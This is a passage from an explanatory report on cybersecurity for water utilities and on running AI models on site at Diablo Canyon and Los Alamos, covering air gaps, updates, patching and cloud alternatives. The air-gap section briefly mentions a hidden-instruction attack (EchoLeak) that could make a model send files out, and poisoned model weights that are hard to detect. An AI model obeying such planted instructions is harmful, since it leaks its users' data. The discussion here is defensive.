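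Operators should therefore list every connection, including those their suppliers installed, before they rely on a push-based design. In SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos estimated that a utility might need days or weeks to find every exposed device, rebuild remote access and check its controllers, while the attacks in Minnesota left it only hours.

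These attacks seem to strengthen the case for manual control. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. They advise utilities to practise the switch and to test their fail-safes.

The attacks exposed weaknesses in both human approval and fail-safes. If an attacker falsifies the readings on a screen, the operator may approve a dangerous action because every number looks normal. The attackers described in CISA's joint warning also disabled shutdown and alarm functions in some controllers, according to Mondaq. A fail-safe that runs on the same controller as the process can fail along with that controller. An important pump should have a separate pressure switch that the controller cannot override, and a gauge that staff can read on site.

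Disconnecting the controllers was the right emergency measure, but permanently losing remote access would be expensive. Suppose a utility has 12 remote pumping stations and an employee must spend 40 minutes visiting each one every day. The visits take eight hours a day and, at $40 an hour, cost $116,800 a year. If a secure gateway costs $2,000 per station to install and $500 a year to run, the utility would pay $30,000 in the first year and $6,000 in later years, and staff could still monitor the pumps from the office. CISA recommends that staff connect through a gateway or an encrypted private network, never directly to the controller. Leaving the stations offline permanently would be excessive security unless the utility could not maintain a gateway safely.

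### Controls that old equipment cannot support

In response to the attacks, some security specialists recommended zero trust, in which a system checks every user and device each time, even those already inside the network. On an office network, this may mean a second proof of identity at login, encrypted connections and frequent patches. But an old controller may lack the computing power for encryption and have no way to ask for a second proof of identity, and patching it may interrupt the water supply. David Sequino of the security company OmniTrust similarly argued in the SC Media article that simply telling operators to patch or add identity checks ignores the physical process. He recommended hardware that proves each device's identity, but a small utility would find this hard to add to controllers it bought long ago.

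A more practical option is to put the checks in front of the controller. A gateway confirms who is connecting, and a firewall lets the controller communicate only with the few machines that need it. Two specialists quoted by SecureWorld favoured dividing the control network into small protected zones, which makes it harder for an intruder who takes over one pump to reach the next. But the gateway can also fail, so the utility needs a way to run the pump without it.

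The FBI and EPA also recommend a much older control, a key switch on some controllers that blocks changes to the program while it is in the "run" position. The switch needs no extra computing power, and a hacker cannot turn it remotely. Staff have to check the program before they turn the key, or they may lock in an attacker's changes. They also have to visit the site for every legitimate change. That is very little work for a pump whose program changes twice a year, but it would be a real obstacle for an AI system that needed to update the controller's program every week.

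The FBI and EPA advise utilities to forecast a year ahead when manufacturers will stop supporting their controllers, and to replace or isolate those controllers. If a replacement is late, the utility should add other protections and set a firm date for removing the old device. Replacing 12 controllers would cost $60,000, assuming each costs $3,000 to buy and $2,000 to install and test. A small utility could spread that over three years by first replacing the controllers for pumps it cannot run by hand and keeping the others behind a gateway until it replaces them.

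## Running the model on site: Diablo Canyon and Los Alamos

An operator that does not want to send data to an AI supplier can run the model on its own premises, as the nine agencies suggested for industrial plants. Two American nuclear sites have done so. The Diablo Canyon power plant in California received the hardware for a document-search system in late 2024. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which helps to maintain the country's nuclear weapons, received an OpenAI model in May 2025. These cases show what running a model on site involves. No attack on either AI system is publicly known, but that does not show how many attacks this protection has prevented.

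### A search tool for a nuclear plant's records

Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), has about 2 billion pages of records on the plant, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Searching them takes long experience, and an engineer may need to know a special number to find a component. A problem with one valve led to a six-month investigation that took staff away from their usual work. PG&E therefore hired Atomic Canyon, a start-up in nearby San Luis Obispo, to install a system called Neutron Enterprise.

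The system turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with a worker's question and returns the passages whose numbers are closest, even if they use different words. A language model can then summarise those passages. Commercial models handled nuclear jargon poorly, so Atomic Canyon trained its own embedding models on about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told the NRC in advance that it would be downloading the documents, so that the commission would not mistake the traffic for a foreign attack.

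Neutron Enterprise runs on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at the plant. It has no cloud access, so internal documents stay on site, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). Oak Ridge says it runs behind a company's firewall, which is weaker than an air gap because a firewall filters a connection rather than removing it.

The system does not help run the reactors. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice-president, calls it a "copilot" and not a decision-maker. Its summaries may contain mistakes, but it does not alter the documents, and staff can go back to their old search methods if it fails. These safeguards do little to protect a worker who reads only the summary, so the plant should require staff to open the original document before acting on a summary.

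PG&E introduced the system in stages. At first, staff could search only public NRC records. Public records didn't need to be kept on site, but doing so prepared the system for internal documents, which PG&E planned to add by the third quarter of 2025. It appears to have added them, since Jordan Tyman, who directs the project at the plant, told Oak Ridge that the tool now drew on Diablo Canyon's own documentation.

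### The time savings and the objections

Zawalick estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents without the tool, roughly the working time of seven or eight people. That is the total search time, not the time the tool saved. PG&E claimed that searches would take seconds instead of hours, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*. Zawalick later reported higher productivity "in certain areas" without giving a number, and nobody appears to have published an independent measurement.

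The system might be worth buying even if it saved much less than PG&E hopes. At $85 an hour, 15,000 hours a year cost $1,275,000. If the server cost $300,000 and lasted four years, a 6% cut in search time would pay for it. PG&E would also have to pay for the software, and Nellis reported in *California's only nuclear plant to use AI* that the companies did not disclose the value of their deal.

Most of the politicians The Markup asked about the project supported it in its limited form, but Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, said she had "many unanswered questions" about safety, oversight and jobs. State senator Scott Wiener welcomed the search tool but wanted the government to be better able to set standards for AI in places like nuclear plants. A report for the NRC in October 2024 found fewer than 100 gaps in the rules on AI, but no practical outside standards that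 could help fill them.

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body, learned of the deal from the press. After two fact-finding visits, it called the plant's use of AI positive and had no safety concerns. Atomic Canyon briefs the NRC voluntarily, which is useful but lets the company decide what to tell the regulator.

Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a non-profit organisation that studies technology, doubted that PG&E would stop at document search. Her doubt was reasonable, because Tyman wants to use the tool to help develop procedures and training, and executives told Utility Dive that it could eventually have a more direct role in plant operations. Writing procedures is riskier than searching them, because a mistake could end up in the instructions that workers follow. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes presentations at an International Atomic Energy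 Agency symposium, including one by a US Department of Energy official, that went much further and imagined AI designing, building and even running nuclear plants. Lauderdale said he did not want AI running a nuclear plant "right now".

In March 2026 Business News Orange County (2026), reposting a Business Insider article, still described Neutron as a tool for finding documents. The plant's future is unsettled. The NRC has renewed its federal licence, but the state's current extension ends in 2030 and a coalition of nearly 50 groups wants to keep it open until 2045, according to Los Angeles Times' *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026). If the plant closes in 2030, PG&E will have about five years to recover the system's cost, although Lauderdale says the system could also help with decommissioning.

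### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the model. All three laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

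An OpenAI representative brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with an armed escort, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes. This kept the weights off the internet but protected them only on the journey. Once the laboratory had a copy, OpenAI had to trust the laboratory's administrators too, and RAND's security levels for weights applied to a second site. Neither organisation appears to have published how the laboratory guards the weights now. PG&E had a simpler task because anyone can download Atomic Canyon's embedding models for free, so only Diablo Canyon's documents need protection.

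Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, but accounts differ on when. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) reported on 15 May that the move was under way, while Keating dates it to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado after a move "earlier this year". The laboratory may have moved the machine in stages. It planned to use Venado for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

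OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations with its researchers who hold security clearances. These consultations may help the laboratory avoid misusing the model. They may also expose classified work to a few OpenAI employees, even though the model cannot send them anything.

Grider, whom Keating interviewed at Los Alamos, said demand was "immediately overwhelming" and that he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. Availability therefore matters more than it did at the start, because staff who have reorganised their work around a model lose more when it stops.

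No newer OpenAI model appears to have been announced for Venado since, but NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. It expects to deploy them fully in 2027 and 2028, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). Their GPUs should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of those in Venado, according to the Russian-language article *Лаборатория Лос-Аламоса начала испытания чипов от Nvidia перед запуском новых суперкомпьютеров* (2026).

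### What an air gap stops

An air gap blocks the most common route into a computer system, so an attacker abroad cannot scan the system for flaws, guess its passwords or flood it with requests. A hidden instruction like the one in the EchoLeak attack could not make the model send files to a server on the internet, though it could still mislead a user or damage records.

Isolation also keeps prompts and documents away from the supplier, so the supplier cannot lose them in a breach or train its next model on them. When a Cloudflare failure cut people off from ChatGPT in November 2025, a model on an isolated network would have kept working.

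A system can be isolated from the internet and still be accessible from outside the building. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia presumably use Venado over secure links between the laboratories, so an intruder on either lab's classified network might be able to reach the model at Los Alamos.

### What an air gap leaves

An insider can still do a great deal of damage on an isolated network. Linwei Ding could not have uploaded Google's documents from one, but he could have photographed them. Muneeb Akhter copied files to a USB drive, which also works without the internet unless the operator disables the ports. A shared AI system that searches everything on a classified network may also quote a document to someone with no permission to read it, so it must check each user's permissions before it retrieves anything.

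Malicious software can also arrive on the drives staff use to carry files in. Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, probably entered an isolated plant on such a drive. Model weights are hard to inspect for tampering because a poisoned model contains the same kind of numbers as a clean one. A matching digital fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file on the way, but not that the model was clean when it was sent.

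Hardware fails just as often behind an air gap. A battery fire like the one in Daejeon would destroy an isolated computer room, and a faulty chip would go on producing wrong results. Isolation can make these failures worse, because the supplier cannot monitor the machines remotely or move the work to another city.

### Getting a new model version in

Neither PG&E nor Los Alamos appears to have published how often it updates its model, how long an update takes or whom it clears to install one. The best documented interval is for Los Alamos's first installation, where the weights arrived about four months after the agreement and the laboratory announced about three months later that the model was running on the classified network. An update should be faster because the contract and the machine already exist.

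An invented laboratory might need five weeks for each new version.

| Step | Who does it | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the new version and its terms | Managers, lawyers and security staff | 10 |
| Copy the weights and carry them to the site | Two cleared couriers | 1 |
| Scan the drives and check the file's fingerprint | Security staff | 2 |
| Test the model on a separate server | Engineers and some of the users | 11 |
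| Install it and keep the old version in reserve | Engineers with access to the network | 1 |

Copying one terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. Approval and testing take up most of the five weeks, so a faster drive would save almost no time.

If the laboratory starts this process with a newly released model every six months, the installed version is five weeks old on its first day of use and 31 weeks old on its last, or 18 weeks on average. Halving the five-week process would lower the average to about 15 weeks. Updating every three months would lower it to about 12 but double the staff's work. At 200 hours per update and $85 an hour, two updates a year cost $34,000 and four cost $68,000.

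The real gap may be much longer. If Venado was still running o3 in November 2026, it had gone 18 months without a new model, although OpenAI had newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. An old model is a serious drawback for writing software, because newer models are much better at it. It matters less for a long study that compares results from year to year, where a supplier who replaced the model without warning would spoil the comparison.

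Diablo Canyon's problem is instead keeping the index current, because a two-year-old embedding model can still find a valve's history but cannot find a procedure that nobody has indexed. PG&E can add new documents every night without bringing anything in from outside. Replacing the embedding model takes longer. The new model's numbers are not comparable with the old one's, so the system has to process every page again. At an assumed 1,000 pages a second, 2 billion pages would take 23 days, though staff could use the old index in the meantime. Atomic Canyon's engineers say a model that reads longer passages roughly halves the data to index.

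### Patches and spare parts

To patch an isolated system, an employee downloads the patch on a connected computer, checks the maker's digital signature, scans the file and copies it to a disc or drive. Someone with access to the protected network then tests and installs it. The drive should not return to the connected computer, because it could carry secrets out. If two people spend six hours each on this every month, the labour costs $12,240 a year at $85 an hour.

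Operators of isolated networks are tempted to let patches pile up until the next convenient date. A short delay may be safe, but skipping several versions makes the eventual update larger and harder to test. Even one patch can stop such a network, as apparently happened at the NSA.

Repairs are a greater threat to availability. Meta's figures for training Llama 3 imply one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, so a server with eight GPUs, like Diablo Canyon's, would stop about once every 6,350 hours. With a spare part on site and a four-hour repair, it would be down for less than six hours a year. If the operator had to order the part, inspect it and find a technician with clearance or an escort, the repair might take 72 hours. That would raise downtime to about 98 hours a year and lower availability to 98.9%. Answering questions strains hardware less than training does, so actual downtime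 would probably be lower.

At the same rate, Venado's 2,560 chips would cause an interruption about every 20 hours. A machine of that size needs trained staff and a stock of parts on site whether or not it is isolated, so the air gap adds relatively little to the cost. The added cost is proportionally larger for a small agency that owns one server. Such an agency also has to pay to replace broken drives that held secret files, because it cannot send them back under warranty.

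### Using a government cloud instead

A cloud company can set aside data centres, or part of one, for government customers and have officials certify the security. In the United States, the FedRAMP programme sets the security checks for cloud services that federal agencies use. The cloud company supplies the hardware, patches and spare parts, and the agency gives up some control over who handles the machines.

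Sandia National Laboratories chose a similar arrangement for less sensitive work. Its *SandiaAI chat* describes how the laboratory set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask about sensitive but unclassified matters. For classified work, Sandia's researchers can use the model on Venado.

Sandia does not appear to have published how long its chat service took to approve. A slow approval can cancel the cloud's main advantage. If the supplier releases a model every three months and officials need four months to approve each one, the newest approved model will be between 17 and 30 weeks old, or about 23 on average. That is older than the 18 weeks in the isolated laboratory example. The cloud would have the newer model only if approval took less than about 11 weeks.

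The cost depends mainly on how much the agency uses the model. Renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year if they run all the time, but $32,000 if the agency needs them for only 2,000 working hours. A $300,000 server that lasts four years costs $75,000 a year regardless of use, plus electricity and someone to maintain it.

For weapons research, isolation is clearly worth these drawbacks, because a leak could do lasting harm and the laboratory already has cleared staff and a separate network. A benefits office with one server and no cleared staff or separate network would usually be better off with a certified cloud. The case for isolation is less clear at Diablo Canyon. Its internal records could help a saboteur, but PG&E could have put the public NRC documents in any cloud and kept only the rest on its own hardware.
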